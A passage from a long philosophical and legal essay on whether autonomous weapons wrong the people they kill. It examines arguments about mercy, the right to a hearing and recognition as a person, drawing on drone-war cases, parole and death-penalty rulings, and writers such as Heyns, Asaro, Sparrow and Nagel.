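Drone crews are the closest comparison for the man in the trench, and Renic's examples are discouraging. Brandon Bryant, who operated American Predator drones, described waiting for a group of men to go to bed and then killing them in their sleep, which he called "cowardly murder". A British operator destroyed a truck while trying to kill two suspected members of Islamic State, then watched them come back to look at the wreck. The operator, whose father used to take him for drives in trucks, felt sorry for them. As the next missile came in, one man threw himself on top of the other. Both died, and the operator believed they were father and son.

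The crew did not spare the target in any of Renic's drone cases. Crews may refuse to fire, but once a strike is authorised they feel pressure from headquarters and from troops on the ground, who may be in danger if the crew refuses. The pilot in Bakhmut, who did act on his pity, is an exception.

So an operator watching through a camera can still feel pity, but the strike often goes ahead anyway. Keeping humans in charge also does not guarantee that Heyns's second threshold is met. Schwarz and Renic, in a reply to Heller, describe officers who approve up to 80 targets an hour nominated by Project Maven, an American military AI system. At 80 an hour, an officer has 45 seconds for each target and hardly any opportunity for a change of heart. A person formally decides each strike, but the person targeted has little more reason for hope than if a machine had decided it.

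### Fear and anger

Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, objects that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a non-existent soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and keeps his worst emotions in check. He cites studies of how people decide under stress. In a Norwegian study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. In a shooting exercise, anxious police officers shot nearly one in five suspects who were trying to surrender, almost double the rate for calmer officers. Simulated combat impaired the thinking of American Rangers and Navy SEALs more than drunkenness does. American soldiers who were angry were more likely to hit and kick non-combatants.

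People in these studies broke rules or made mistakes, which is different from failing to show mercy. The studies are still relevant to mercy because an army cannot have soldiers who feel pity but not fear or anger. The person who judges whether a killing is lawful also judges whether a lawful killing is warranted, and may kill even when the law forbids it.

A human pilot may pity the man in the trench, but may also enjoy killing him. United Nations investigators concluded in 2025 that Russian drone crews in Ukraine had hunted and killed civilians in and around the city of Kherson, and that the killings were crimes against humanity. These crews could see their victims on a screen, just as the pilot in Bakhmut could. UN monitors have also documented executions of prisoners during the war, most of them by Russian troops. Machines, by contrast, have no wish to humiliate anyone, as Zając points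 out.

Schwarz and Renic answer that the critics never assumed that soldiers are mostly good. They think it matters that a machine does not understand what a life is worth or how horrible a violent death is, even if the humans it replaces often forget. They also think Heller compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. One of his figures for how well machines recognise weapons comes from a company's promotional video for a scanner meant for places like shopping malls and hotels.

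Heller takes up these points in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He accepts that company claims deserve suspicion, but insists that how machines compare with soldiers is an empirical question whose answer will vary with the kind of fighting. He says he will join the campaign to ban the machines if they never come to comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. He suspects that his opponents would not change their minds if the machines did comply better, and he calls their position "anthropo-optimism".

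Heller's demand for evidence is fair when it concerns compliance with the law, but he does not meet it himself on mercy. He maintains that sparing lawful targets is more likely to make war less humane than more humane, and relies on a case Walzer discusses from Anzio, Italy, in the Second World War. Some British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed, and decided to frighten him away instead of killing him. Heller remarks that this German may have gone on to execute prisoners or murder Jews. The German may instead have surrendered the following week, and nobody has traced what became of the men in such stories. The soldiers' sergeant made the better objection that the German's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were.

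Heller also argues that mercy does an army little harm only while it is rare. If enough soldiers spared the enemy, their side would lose, which would be a disaster if it was defending itself against aggression. This is a good reason for an army not to encourage mercy as a general practice, but it does not show that soldiers should never be merciful. Heyns's argument depends only on mercy in rare cases.

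### Restraint as a policy

An autonomous weapon can refrain from attacking lawful targets. Armies often issue rules of engagement that let troops open fire in fewer situations than the law does, and engineers could build such rules into a machine. A commander could instruct drones to ignore men who are asleep, bathing or running away without weapons. A weapon that used all the force the law permits, which worries Heyns as well as Shany and Shereshevsky, would do so because the people who ordered it chose that.

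Zając thinks rules of this kind could deal with the cases he finds most troubling, which involve child soldiers and people whom an army has forced to fight by threatening to kill them or their families. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, has described how the Taliban used a child of about six as a lookout while his small unit was watching a village in Afghanistan. The unit did not regard shooting the child as an option, and accepted the risk of an attack by a much larger force. Zając admits that a machine without special instructions would treat the child like any other combatant. But an army could tell its machines to hold fire on very small people, and since it would not be risking its own soldiers, it could try harder to capture child soldiers alive. For situations too complicated for the rules, he would let accompanying soldiers turn off the machine's autonomous mode.

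Whether this would be mercy depends on who is supposed to be merciful. A commander who tells drones to leave bathing men alone, out of concern for those men, meets the definition, because he spares people he may lawfully kill and does so for their sake. A government similarly shows mercy when it grants an amnesty to prisoners it has never met, and Grant did not know the men on the bridge individually either. If Leveringhaus is right that such weapons carry out decisions made by people, those people can decide to be merciful as well as to kill.

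A policy leaves out details that nobody thought of in advance. No staff officer would have written a rule about lit cigarettes. A policy also does little for a soldier who begs. Begging helps him only if the rules mention it, and if the rule were to spare anyone who begs, every soldier would soon learn to beg. His plea has a small chance of working on a human pilot because no one has promised that it will.

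Shany and Shereshevsky admit that their argument would be weaker against machines that imitated human restraint. They reply that there are few signs that states plan to build them, that a machine trained to imitate soldiers might also pick up their vengefulness, and that even its restraint would follow a script. But this reply is hard to defend given their own account of what is lost. They want the outcome to stay open until the last moment, even if it depends on "sheer whim". An army could satisfy that by programming its drones to spare one lawful target in a hundred at random. Nobody under the drone could then be certain of dying, yet few people would think the army had restored what Heyns fears losing. Evidently an unpredictable outcome is not enough, and somebody has to spare the man because of something about him.

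Machines are also less limited to following a fixed list than they were in 2018. Engineers can now give a general-purpose model a broad instruction, such as to hold fire when a killing would be lawful but pointless, and the model can apply it to situations that nobody foresaw. It might detect that a man is exhausted or very young and leave him alone. It may not do this for his sake, but the premise that autonomous weapons cannot spare lawful targets is still false. A narrower premise is still plausible, that no person will have looked at this man and decided to let him live.

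### No right to mercy

Zając, a philosopher at the University of Warsaw, thinks the argument from mercy is the only argument from dignity against autonomous weapons that does not reduce to some other objection, but he still rejects it. Enemy soldiers have a right to the protections of the laws of war, including protection from needless suffering and from attack once they have surrendered. In his view, their right to have others recognise the value of their lives entitles them to these protections and nothing more, so nobody owes them mercy as well.

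Zając also doubts that mercy does much good. In the week after Grant held back his artillery, his troops had to fight the men he had spared, and Grant worried that they would escape and become guerrillas. But Grant knew the wider situation and had the authority to put his men at risk. A private lacks that knowledge and authority, so when he spares an enemy he puts his comrades in danger without their consent. Zając concludes that mercy by ordinary soldiers fighting for a just cause probably does more harm than good on average, and that soldiers whose cause is unjust should not be fighting at all.

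This oversimplifies many real wars. Zając himself makes an exception for the First World War, which he regards as unjust on both sides and in which conscripts who refused to fight faced severe punishment. Sparing an enemy there could lead to an unspoken local truce that saved lives in both trenches. Conscripts still fight in wars, some against their will, and a soldier cannot always know whether his side's cause is just.

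Zając also predicts that the problem will mostly disappear, because no army would send badly trained conscripts against machines that are certain to kill them. He compares the machine gun, which in his account ended cavalry charges without first causing endless slaughter. But armies went on sending infantry against machine guns for years. Ukraine may overcount the Russians its drones have killed, but its figures hardly suggest that commanders stop sending men forward once drones can find them.

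His strongest point is that showing mercy to an enemy, when it is right, may be a way of respecting the principle of military necessity, which allows only the force that a legitimate military aim requires. He suspects that such an enemy usually poses little threat now or later, and that killing him would serve no military purpose. Most states read the law less strictly, so a killing can be lawful in their view even when it serves no such purpose. Shany and Shereshevsky recall that key states and commentators largely rejected the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, which told attackers to use the least harmful means even against lawful targets.

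If it is wrong to kill someone pointlessly, a soldier whose death would achieve nothing has a moral claim to his life, even though the law does not enforce it. If he begs to be spared, he is asking for something his attacker owes him, even if the attacker thinks of it as a kindness. Heyns's second threshold, which he describes as a judgement that force is necessary and warranted, covers such cases. A machine would spare the soldier if it could judge whether his death would serve any purpose. If it could not, it would kill people whom it is wrong to kill, so this objection is again about accuracy, though by a moral standard rather than a legal one.

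The remaining case is pure mercy, which means sparing a man even though killing him would help one's own side. The begging soldier is asking for this if he will be back in the front line next month.

### Mercy for people who resemble the killer

Lussu spared a man who smoked, as he did. Orwell spared one who suddenly looked like a fellow creature, and the British drone operator felt pity because a truck reminded him of his father. If mercy depends on resemblance, people with a different language, religion or skin colour will receive less of it, and those whom wartime propaganda has dehumanised will receive the least. Renic acknowledges that mercy often conflicts with equal justice. He also cites the psychologist Paul Bloom, who argues that empathy can serve cruelty, as when an interrogator uses it to find a prisoner's weaknesses.

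Abolishing mercy for this reason would be odd. The men Orwell did shoot at had no complaint that he spared the man holding up his trousers, because he was entitled to shoot at all of them. Shooting him too would have made their treatment equal, but the others would have gained nothing. The charge of unfairness is more serious when mercy follows a pattern. If an army's pilots spared only enemies who shared their religion, the rest could reasonably feel that the army valued their lives less. A published policy of sparing any sleeping man would be fairer than relying on a pilot's sympathies, and machines might apply it more evenly.

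The unfairness weakens the idea that anyone has a right to mercy, because a right can't depend on whether someone happens to light a cigarette at the right moment. It also counts against including whim, as Shany and Shereshevsky are willing to do, since prejudice is most easily hidden in whims. It is less of a problem for Heyns, who wants someone to consider whether this death is warranted. A man's youth or exhaustion may be relevant to that question, but his resemblance to the pilot is not.

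### Losing a chance one had no right to

The begging soldier might still complain that somebody took away his chance of mercy. For comparison, a rich man who receives begging letters has no duty to answer any of them. If a neighbour steals the letters from his doorstep, their writers have a grievance against the neighbour, though they had no right to the money. But if the rich man tells his secretary to throw the letters away unread, he wrongs nobody, because he is refusing in advance requests that he was free to refuse individually.

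An army that replaces its pilots with machines looks more like the rich man than the neighbour. Mercy was the army's to give through its soldiers, and it has decided to give none. It could also have withheld mercy by forbidding its pilots to spare lawful targets, or by using artillery, and few people would say that such an army had wronged each man it killed. The soldiers a pilot would have spared are worse off, but that does not mean the army has wronged them.

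The argument from hope does not change this. Heller cites the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who asks whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the aircraft's commander could in principle be merciful, if hoping for mercy is futile. Heyns would answer that a very small chance still differs from none. But a man in a trench can seldom tell whether anyone is watching through the drone's camera. If the wrong lay in taking away his hope, an army could avoid it by keeping secret which of its drones were autonomous. Men would then spend their last seconds pleading with nobody, which seems worse than knowing the truth.

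The comparison with the rich man is incomplete, because killing needs a justification that keeping one's money does not. The permission to kill in war might therefore depend on someone first considering the person who is going to die. If it does, the begging soldier can complain that the army sent a machine and nobody considered him, even though a pilot who had considered him could have killed him anyway. That complaint would need to rest on a right to be considered, which is different from a right to mercy.

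## The right to a hearing before a death is decided

Officials owe people a hearing in matters far smaller than life and death. In 1863 an English court ruled that a local board could not demolish a builder's half-finished house without first hearing him. By comparison, it seems strange that an army may kill the begging soldier without a hearing, but whether it is strange depends on what hearings are for.

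### Accuracy and respect

One purpose of a hearing is to prevent mistakes, because the person affected often knows something that the decider doesn't. The US Supreme Court relied on this in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), when it considered whether the government could stop a man's disability benefits before hearing him. The Court weighed what he stood to lose, how far a hearing would reduce the risk of error, and what hearings would cost the government. It decided that written evidence and a later hearing were enough. On this approach, a hearing is valuable only because it prevents errors.

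Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, objected that this leaves out what a procedure does to the people who go through it. In 1981 he looked for a "dignitary theory" of due process, the American term for the fair procedure a state owes people before taking their life, liberty or property. He pointed out that people distinguish between losing and being treated unfairly, though he conceded that they may sometimes complain about a procedure only because they dislike the result. On the dignitary view, as Lahav (2012) puts it, taking part in legal proceedings matters because it shows respect for the individual.

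In his 2009 lecture *Law, Dignity and Self-Control*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron connects this respect with the way law works. Law mostly relies on people to understand rules and apply them to their own conduct, which he contrasts with herding cows with a cattle prod. Someone who can follow a rule can also explain what he did and why the rule doesn't fit his case. Waldron later wrote that applying a rule to a person differs from deciding what to do about "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house", because a person has a point of view.

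Lord Reed quoted that remark with approval in the UK Supreme Court's *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013). Three prisoners had asked to appear before the board that decides whether prisoners are safe to release, and the board had refused and decided their cases on paper. Osborn had gone back to prison on the day of his release for breaking its conditions, and he had explanations to offer. The judges held unanimously that the board had treated all three unfairly. A hearing helps the board decide well, and also serves a prisoner's legitimate interest in taking part in a decision about him, where he has something useful to contribute.

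### When a hearing could not change the result

A hearing that could not change the result would not prevent mistakes, but the person might still be owed one out of respect. After Osborn, the Parole Board told its members in its *Oral hearings practice guidance* that they could no longer refuse a hearing on the ground that it would make no material difference.

In *Daniel Brockie, R (on the application of) v The Parole Board* (2025), Judge Tindal saw no realistic chance that the board would release Brockie, who had absconded nine days after leaving prison and stayed at large for 26 months. He still accepted that fairness can require a hearing purely so that a prisoner can take part, for instance if a disability prevents him from making his case in writing. He did not order a hearing for Brockie, whose lawyers had already written everything that could be said. But the board member who turned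 down their request had not engaged with it, so the judge ordered a new decision.

Tindal also repeats an old judicial remark, used earlier by Lord Reed, that even God heard Adam before expelling him from Eden. God knew everything, so he cannot have needed Adam's evidence. If he still owed Adam a hearing, an army whose machines never made a mistake might also owe one to the people they kill, so accuracy, the usual defence of autonomous weapons, may not be enough.

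However, a hearing can fail to change the result in two ways. God heard Adam knowing that he had no good defence, but would presumably have spared him if he had had one. A judge who would convict whatever the defendant said only pretends to hold a hearing, which shows the defendant little respect. So even a hearing held out of respect needs a decider who would have decided differently given a good answer. A pilot whose orders forbid him to spare lawful targets cannot give the begging soldier a hearing, however patiently he watches him.

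The parole cases also apply only partly to killing. Some of the reasons for hearing a prisoner who has no chance of release concern his future, since the board's findings affect which courses he must take and how later reviews go. A man about to be killed has no such future. He can still claim respect, but Lord Reed limited that claim to people who have something relevant to say. The carrier whom troops forced into the trench does, because he is a civilian. The begging soldier does only if, as Heyns believes, somebody must judge whether his death is warranted as well as whether it is lawful.

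### Asaro's argument from due process

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) argues against these weapons on the grounds of due process. No law fits every situation, so people have to interpret it. Asaro concludes that due process includes the right to question a rule and its application to one's own case, and to "make an appeal to informed human rationality and understanding". He holds that no automated process can provide this. He argues that human judgement goes beyond any system of fixed rules and that justice partly consists in humans judging humans, so a machine would not be an acceptable substitute however well it performed.

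He then argues that a military commander can delegate the authority to kill because the subordinate who receives it is also a responsible human being, and the commander must supervise him. A machine is not a responsible agent, so nobody can delegate this authority to it, and a human must review every attack.

Asaro is persuasive about the need for interpretation. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and he quotes the Red Cross guidance on what counts as direct: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it in one step, and must be meant to help one side against the other. Bringing food and water to a trench does not harm anyone in one step, so the carrier is probably still protected. The answer might be different if he had brought ammunition, and nobody can tell such cases apart by looking at body shapes.

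Asaro's view of what computers can do has aged less well. In 2012 he wrote that no known system could draw insight from incompatible perspectives on a case. Language models can now set out conflicting readings of a rule, weigh them and respond to objections. His claim that justice must be human could still hold, but it needs a defence that doesn't rely on computers being unable to do this. He is right that the laws of war presuppose human agents, but when states wrote those laws, only humans could have applied them.

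The step from courts to battlefields is the weakest part of the argument. A defendant is entitled to answer because somebody has accused him of something, but a soldier in a trench is not accused of anything, and killing him is not a punishment. In Hamdi v. Rumsfeld (2004), the US Supreme Court decided that an American held as an enemy fighter could challenge his detention before a neutral decision-maker. The main opinion added that initial captures on the battlefield do not require this process. If soldiers can seize a man without a hearing, it is hard to see how the same principles could entitle him to one before they shoot at him.

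Human rights law does not guarantee a hearing in war. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) cites the view of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, that a killing can be arbitrary because it lacked due process. But the report accepts that in war an arbitrary killing means one that breaks the laws of war, and those laws don't require a hearing.

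Asaro's argument also shifts from being heard to being considered. A judge has to listen to the accused, but Asaro requires only that a human think before killing, not that he listen to the target. A pilot could meet that requirement by studying a man in a trench for ten minutes with the sound off, which may be worth something but doesn't give the man a hearing.

Asaro's standard also rules out many of the lethal decisions humans make now. He accepts that a badly trained person who confirms targets from a list, with no time to think, may be "no better than an automaton". He wants deciders to have training, information and enough time to deliberate, but the officers who approve up to 80 targets an hour with Project Maven do not have that time. The objection that nobody really considers the people on the list applies to these officers as it would to a machine.

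### Sentences that the law fixes in advance

Heyns compares autonomous weapons with mandatory death sentences. A legislature that requires death for everyone convicted of a certain crime decides about people it has never met, based on imagined cases. He thinks whoever programs or activates an autonomous weapon does the same.

The leading American case is Woodson v. North Carolina (1976). Four men had robbed a shop, and one shot the cashier dead. James Woodson had stayed in the car. He said another robber had forced him to come along by hitting him and threatening to kill him. The jury convicted him of first-degree murder, for which state law allowed no sentence but death. The Supreme Court struck the law down as cruel and unusual punishment. The main opinion objected that the law treated convicted people as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass" and excluded any compassionate reason for sparing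 one of them.

The UN Human Rights Committee reasoned similarly in 2000, in the case of Eversley Thompson, whom a court in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had sentenced to death for murder. The sentence was mandatory for that category of crime, whatever the circumstances of the man or the killing, so the Committee found that executing him would be arbitrary. The Committee did not think the chance to ask for a pardon protected him enough, because officials may grant or refuse pardons for all sorts of reasons.

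Woodson and Thompson could both deny their guilt at trial, but no one decided whether death was warranted in their particular cases. Heyns says autonomous weapons remove this kind of decision, a human judgement that a lawful killing is also warranted. The comparison therefore supports the begging soldier more than the carrier, who objects that he isn't a lawful target at all.

The phrase "undifferentiated mass" also describes how the laws of war treat soldiers, whom an enemy may kill for belonging to an army, whatever their character or history. If that were the wrong in Woodson, human pilots would commit it too when they attack soldiers. Heyns can reply that the laws of war only permit the killing, so a soldier can still decide against it, much as a judge can when the death sentence is optional. An army that programs its weapons to attack every lawful target removes this discretion, as North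 Carolina's mandatory death sentence did. But an army could instead program its weapons to spare some lawful targets, which would make them less like a mandatory sentence.

The history of North Carolina's law further complicates the comparison. In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down death penalty laws that gave juries so much freedom that sentences were arbitrary. North Carolina responded by removing juries' discretion altogether. Defenders of autonomous weapons similarly hope to remove human fear and anger from killing. Heyns thinks consistency is too blunt for the complexity of life and isn't a virtue in itself, since a genocide can also be consistent. On the same day as Woodson, the Court upheld a Georgia law that kept the jury's discretion but guided it. The Court was choosing between a fixed rule and guided judgement, and didn't have to consider whether a machine could exercise that judgement.

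A judge also has a prisoner in a cell and can take weeks over the sentence, whereas a soldier who takes too long may be killed. Heyns acknowledges that decisions in war respond to an emergency, and he asks for human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, though not necessarily before every shot. This is a sensible rule for war, but it weakens his comparison. A judge who thought carefully about a whole group of murderers and then sentenced them together would be doing what the Court condemned in Woodson.

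### Execution and the right to ask for mercy

How much of a hearing someone is owed before he is killed seems to depend mainly on why he is to be killed and how dangerous it is to wait. A condemned prisoner has the strongest claim, because the state means to kill him for something it says he did and he threatens nobody while locked up. He is owed a trial and an appeal, and under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights he also has the right to seek a pardon or a lighter sentence.

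A prisoner who seeks a pardon is pleading for mercy, since he can do so while admitting that his sentence is lawful and just. He has no right to a pardon, but the Committee says that a state may not execute him until it has meaningfully considered his request. In 2000 the Privy Council in London, sitting as Jamaica's highest court, ruled that condemned prisoners there must be able to see the material given to the body that advises on mercy and respond to it. So a right to have a plea for mercy considered makes sense even though nobody has a right to mercy. The begging soldier wants something like this right, but no treaty gives it to him.

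A machine that decided death sentences or pardons would replace the fullest hearing anyone gets. Heyns calls it unthinkable for a computer to have the final say on a death sentence, even in the most authoritarian regime.

### Police warnings

Armed police have less time than a judge, but they still owe a suspect a chance to respond. UN principles adopted in 1990 require officers to identify themselves and give a clear warning before they use firearms, with enough time for the person to obey, unless a warning would be too dangerous or plainly pointless. This is close to a hearing, even if the suspect says nothing, because his response can affect the decision. If he drops a knife, the officer must take this into account, since police may shoot to kill only when they have no other way to protect life.

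The same principles encourage states to train police in persuasion, negotiation and mediation. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) said a machine was unlikely to be intelligent enough to "talk down" a person and end a standoff. Machines can now hold long conversations, so that assumption is no longer safe. The report also argued that people connect more readily with a human, and that someone facing a robot might not know how to behave and might look threatening by accident. These predictions are about how the suspect would react, so they could hold even if the machine were very capable.

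Akkuş (2022), in *Positive Human Rights Obligation of States*, stresses that the duty to avoid killing begins when police plan an operation. His example is the 1988 shooting in Gibraltar, where British soldiers killed three members of the Irish Republican Army who they believed could set off a car bomb by remote control. None of the three was armed or carried a detonator. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed in the danger, but it found that the authorities had planned and controlled the operation with too little care for the suspects' lives. By this reasoning, a police force that sends out a machine unable to respond when a suspect surrenders is at fault before the machine fires. Akkuş goes further, concluding that autonomous weapons cannot meet states' duties in policing. A machine that gave warnings and responded properly to the answers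 would be harder to rule out on this ground, although he also argues for a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions.

### People on lists

States also kill particular people they have chosen by name. The Israeli Supreme Court ruled on this practice in 2006, after two human rights groups challenged Israel's killing of suspected militants in the Palestinian territories. It held that such killings are neither always lawful nor always unlawful. The army must have thoroughly checked information about who the person is and what he does, it must arrest him instead if it reasonably can, and it must not cause excessive harm to bystanders. After each attack, there must be an independent investigation into whether it hit the right person and why. These rules require the army to consider the target carefully, but they don't let him speak in his own defense before the attack, and he is dead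 by the time of the investigation.

In 2012, US Attorney General Eric Holder defended the killing of American citizens abroad by saying that the Constitution guarantees due process, not judicial process. In his view, officials could give a citizen due process by deliberating carefully among themselves.

Two journalists tested this in court in 2017. Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera reporter, had learned from leaked documents that an American surveillance program that analysed phone and travel records had flagged him as a possible member of al-Qaeda. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militants, and reporters who meet such people travel much as their couriers do. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American working in Syria, said that five air strikes had narrowly missed him in 2016. Both believed they were on a list of people to be killed and wanted a chance to clear their names.

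In 2018 a federal judge dismissed Zaidan's claim because the documents did not show that anyone had decided to kill him. She let Kareem continue because, as a citizen, he had a right to due process. The government then argued that the case would expose state secrets, and in 2019 she dismissed his claim too. An appeals court ended the suit in 2021 because Kareem had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American and aimed at him. The courts never finally decided whether he was owed a hearing. He could not get one without showing that he was a target, and the government would neither confirm nor deny that he was.

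Malik Jalal, an elder from Waziristan in north-western Pakistan, pleaded for his life in public because no office would receive his plea. He wrote in *The Independent* in April 2016 that missiles had been fired at him four times and that he had been told he was on the American kill list. He said he belonged to a local committee that worked for peace with the Taliban, and he travelled to Britain to ask for the attempts on his life to stop. Nobody outside the government could check whether he was on a list or whether what he said about himself was true.

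Officials in such cases may spend weeks or months on one name, so a lack of time cannot excuse the lack of a hearing. A better excuse is that a warning would help a guilty man hide, but a government could let a lawyer argue for him in secret, or accept statements from people who fear they are on a list without confirming whether they are. Zaidan's explanation for his travels would have been worth reading whether a person or a machine had flagged him.

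Humans had already denied Jalal a hearing, so it would have made no difference in that respect if the drone above him flew autonomously. Software that chose whom to target might make matters worse by removing the officials who now at least deliberate about it. Otherwise, the complaint about the lack of a hearing is the same with or without autonomous weapons.

### An unknown enemy in battle

A soldier whom the enemy encounters in battle has the weakest claim to a hearing. His attackers don't know his name, they target him for what he is rather than for anything he did, and they may die if they wait. The law gives him no hearing, so autonomous weapons would remove an existing hearing mainly from people who face the police or the courts. An army that uses these weapons against enemy soldiers takes away the chance that somebody might choose to listen to them, but they never had a right to that.

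However, hearings are denied in battle because of danger and haste, and both reasons are weaker when a drone hovers over one wounded man. A drone can stop to ask questions, at least for a while, where a rifleman at the edge of the trench could not safely do so. Attackers must already do everything feasible to verify their targets, and a loudspeaker and a microphone make it feasible to ask the man who he is. The carrier therefore has a good claim to be asked, and to have his answer count, if there is real doubt about him, whether a pilot or a machine controls the drone. The begging soldier cannot use this argument, because nobody doubts that he is a soldier.

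## Being killed by someone who can recognise you as a person

Even if the begging soldier has no right to mercy or to a hearing, he may still mind that his killer is a machine. He may want somebody to be there when he speaks, even if the answer is no. A pilot who watches him beg and then fires has at least refused his plea. The recognition the soldier wants is for his killer to see him as a person to whom others owe reasons, not as an object to remove.

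### Nagel on hostility

This view owes most to *War and Massacre* (1972), written by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel during the Vietnam War. The paper tries to explain why some acts of war are wrong however much good they might do. Nagel observes that war is a relation between people, and that hostility towards a person has to respond to something about him. A passenger who thinks a taxi driver has overcharged him may argue about the fare, but if he taunts the driver about his accent, he attacks something unrelated to the quarrel. Nagel's rule is that whatever we do to someone on purpose must be "aimed at him as a subject". It should express an attitude to him, and he should be able to recognise that attitude as directed at him. Without this, an attack becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation".

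Killing can meet this standard. Nagel thinks a machine-gunner who shoots back at an enemy throwing grenades at him treats that enemy as a human being, because he is responding directly to the threat. Shooting the enemy's wife and children to distract him would not meet the standard. Nagel also suggests, tentatively, that an attacker should be able to justify what he does to the victim himself, not only to the world at large. A soldier with a bayonet can say "It's either you or me," but a torturer has nothing comparable to say to his prisoner.

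The forced carrier has a strong complaint under this rule. Nagel holds that people who merely meet soldiers' needs as human beings, for instance by supplying food, are not part of the threat, so attacking them is wrong even though an army has to eat. The begging soldier has a weaker complaint. The officer who sent an autonomous drone could tell him that he belongs to the enemy army and has a rifle within reach. That reason is about him, and a human pilot would have no better one. Nagel's rule limits whom an army may attack and how cruelly, and he condemns napalm and flamethrowers in all circumstances he can imagine. Writing in 1972, he had no cause to ask whether a machine might choose the target.

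### Sparrow's argument and his concession

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow takes from Nagel the idea that the rules about whom soldiers may attack rest on respect for persons. To apply those rules, an attacker has to consider what makes this person a lawful target. The attacker acknowledges the target's humanity by allowing that he might have a right not to be attacked. When a machine makes the decision, nobody stands in this relation to the target. Sparrow writes that, in some fundamental sense, no one decides whether the target should live or die. The killing therefore seems disrespectful, however reliably the machine identifies soldiers.

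Sparrow then points out that this argument may be wrong to treat the machine as the killer. A machine that is not a moral agent might be only a tool with which an officer kills, and the relation that matters would then be between the officer and the people who die. The officer does not know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. The machine's targets may not even be settled at launch, but neither are the victims of a mine when it is laid, since it kills whoever triggers it. If people who use cruise missiles and mines can still respect their enemies, Sparrow sees no clear reason why an officer who launches an autonomous weapon could not.

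He does not think this settles the matter, because the more a machine's defenders praise it for making complex decisions by itself, the harder it is for them to call it a mere tool that carries out its commander's intentions. But he accepts that at least some of the autonomous weapons under development will probably have no agency, and the strong version of his argument does not apply to those.

### Weapons that leave nobody to plead with

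Sparrow's concession leads to the main objection to this line of thought. Suppose a shell hits the trench before any drone arrives. The crew that fired it never saw the three men, who had no time to raise their hands or speak. A sniper's victim has no more chance to speak, and the soldier who laid a mine may be asleep or dead when it explodes. Most people accept artillery as an ordinary means of war, even though it gives a man less chance to plead for his life than many autonomous weapons would, since a machine overhead might at least respond to raised hands. The critic must therefore either condemn these weapons too or explain what is special about the machine.

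A critic can accept the first option. Nagel mentions in a footnote, without pursuing the idea, that modern war may be too impersonal and large-scale to be an acceptable form of hostility between people, in which case his principles would amount to pacifism in practice. Some campaigners already extend their criticism beyond autonomous weapons. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) quotes the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' warning that remote platforms also reduce people "to data points". This position is consistent, but it gives up the claim that the wrong begins when a machine chooses the target.

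The sniper is the easiest case for the critic to explain. His victim cannot address him, but he sees the victim, often closely enough to notice that the man is young or is lighting a cigarette, and decides to kill him. A critic who cares about recognition more than about pleading therefore need not object to snipers. Anti-personnel mines are also fairly easy, because many critics willingly condemn them and a treaty already bans them for its member states. Artillery and cruise missiles are the hard cases, since armies constantly use them against people whom nobody on the firing side has seen.

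Heyns's reply that the chance of mercy has never quite disappeared from war does not cover mines, because nobody can relent once a person has stepped on one. He would have to class mines with autonomous weapons, which he could readily do. A human who fires blind is a harder case for him. A frightened soldier who holds his rifle above a wall and empties it without looking is free to stop at any moment, but nothing the people on the other side do can make him relent, because he neither sees nor hears them. Either his freedom to stop is enough to preserve the hope of mercy, in which case a commander's freedom to recall an autonomous drone is too, or his victims are as badly off as the machine's.

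Heyns's point applies better to war as a whole than to single weapons. Shells and mines have always been used alongside soldiers who sometimes relented, so they never removed all hope of mercy from war. But an army that used a few autonomous drones alongside many human pilots would not remove it either. His reply is a reason to keep some humans in the fighting, but a much weaker reason to object to any particular machine.

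### A right that soldiers give up only to each other

The philosophers Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, offer a more precise answer. They begin by asking why soldiers on opposite sides may kill each other. On their view, everyone starts with a right not to be attacked. A person who becomes a soldier gives up that right towards enemy soldiers, who give up the same right towards him. Soldiers don't literally make this agreement, but they are treated as if they had, because it lets each side defend its own people under rules that limit the suffering. A soldier gives up his right only to enemy soldiers who follow those rules, so an ordinary civilian who kills him still wrongs him.

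The next step is that only someone who can have duties can receive a permission to kill. Skerker and colleagues illustrate what this takes with a landlord. She understands that she may not build an addition on a building that belongs to someone else, and she can endorse this duty because she expects other owners to respect her property. She also understands that she need not use every right she has. If a tenant falls behind with the rent because of a serious illness, she may evict him, but she can choose to wait. In the authors' view a machine could follow the rule about other people's buildings, but it could not grasp it as a moral rule. It does not value a life of its own, so it cannot appreciate what another life is worth to the person living it. (Whether a more advanced machine could do so is a separate question.)

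Soldiers therefore cannot have given a machine the right to kill them. An officer cannot pass his own permission to kill on to a machine either, just as an accountant who may read a client's papers may not send them to another firm. If he sends the machine anyway, he wrongs the soldiers it kills, even if it chooses only lawful targets. The sick tenant's position is close to that of the begging soldier. The tenant has no right to stay, but he is at least dealing with someone who can let him stay.

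This account does separate autonomous weapons from cruise missiles. A missile officer on a submarine never sees his victims, but he makes the targeting decision himself and can grapple with what it means, so he is the kind of being to whom his victims gave up their right. On this account, the same is true of guns, because the soldier chooses the target.

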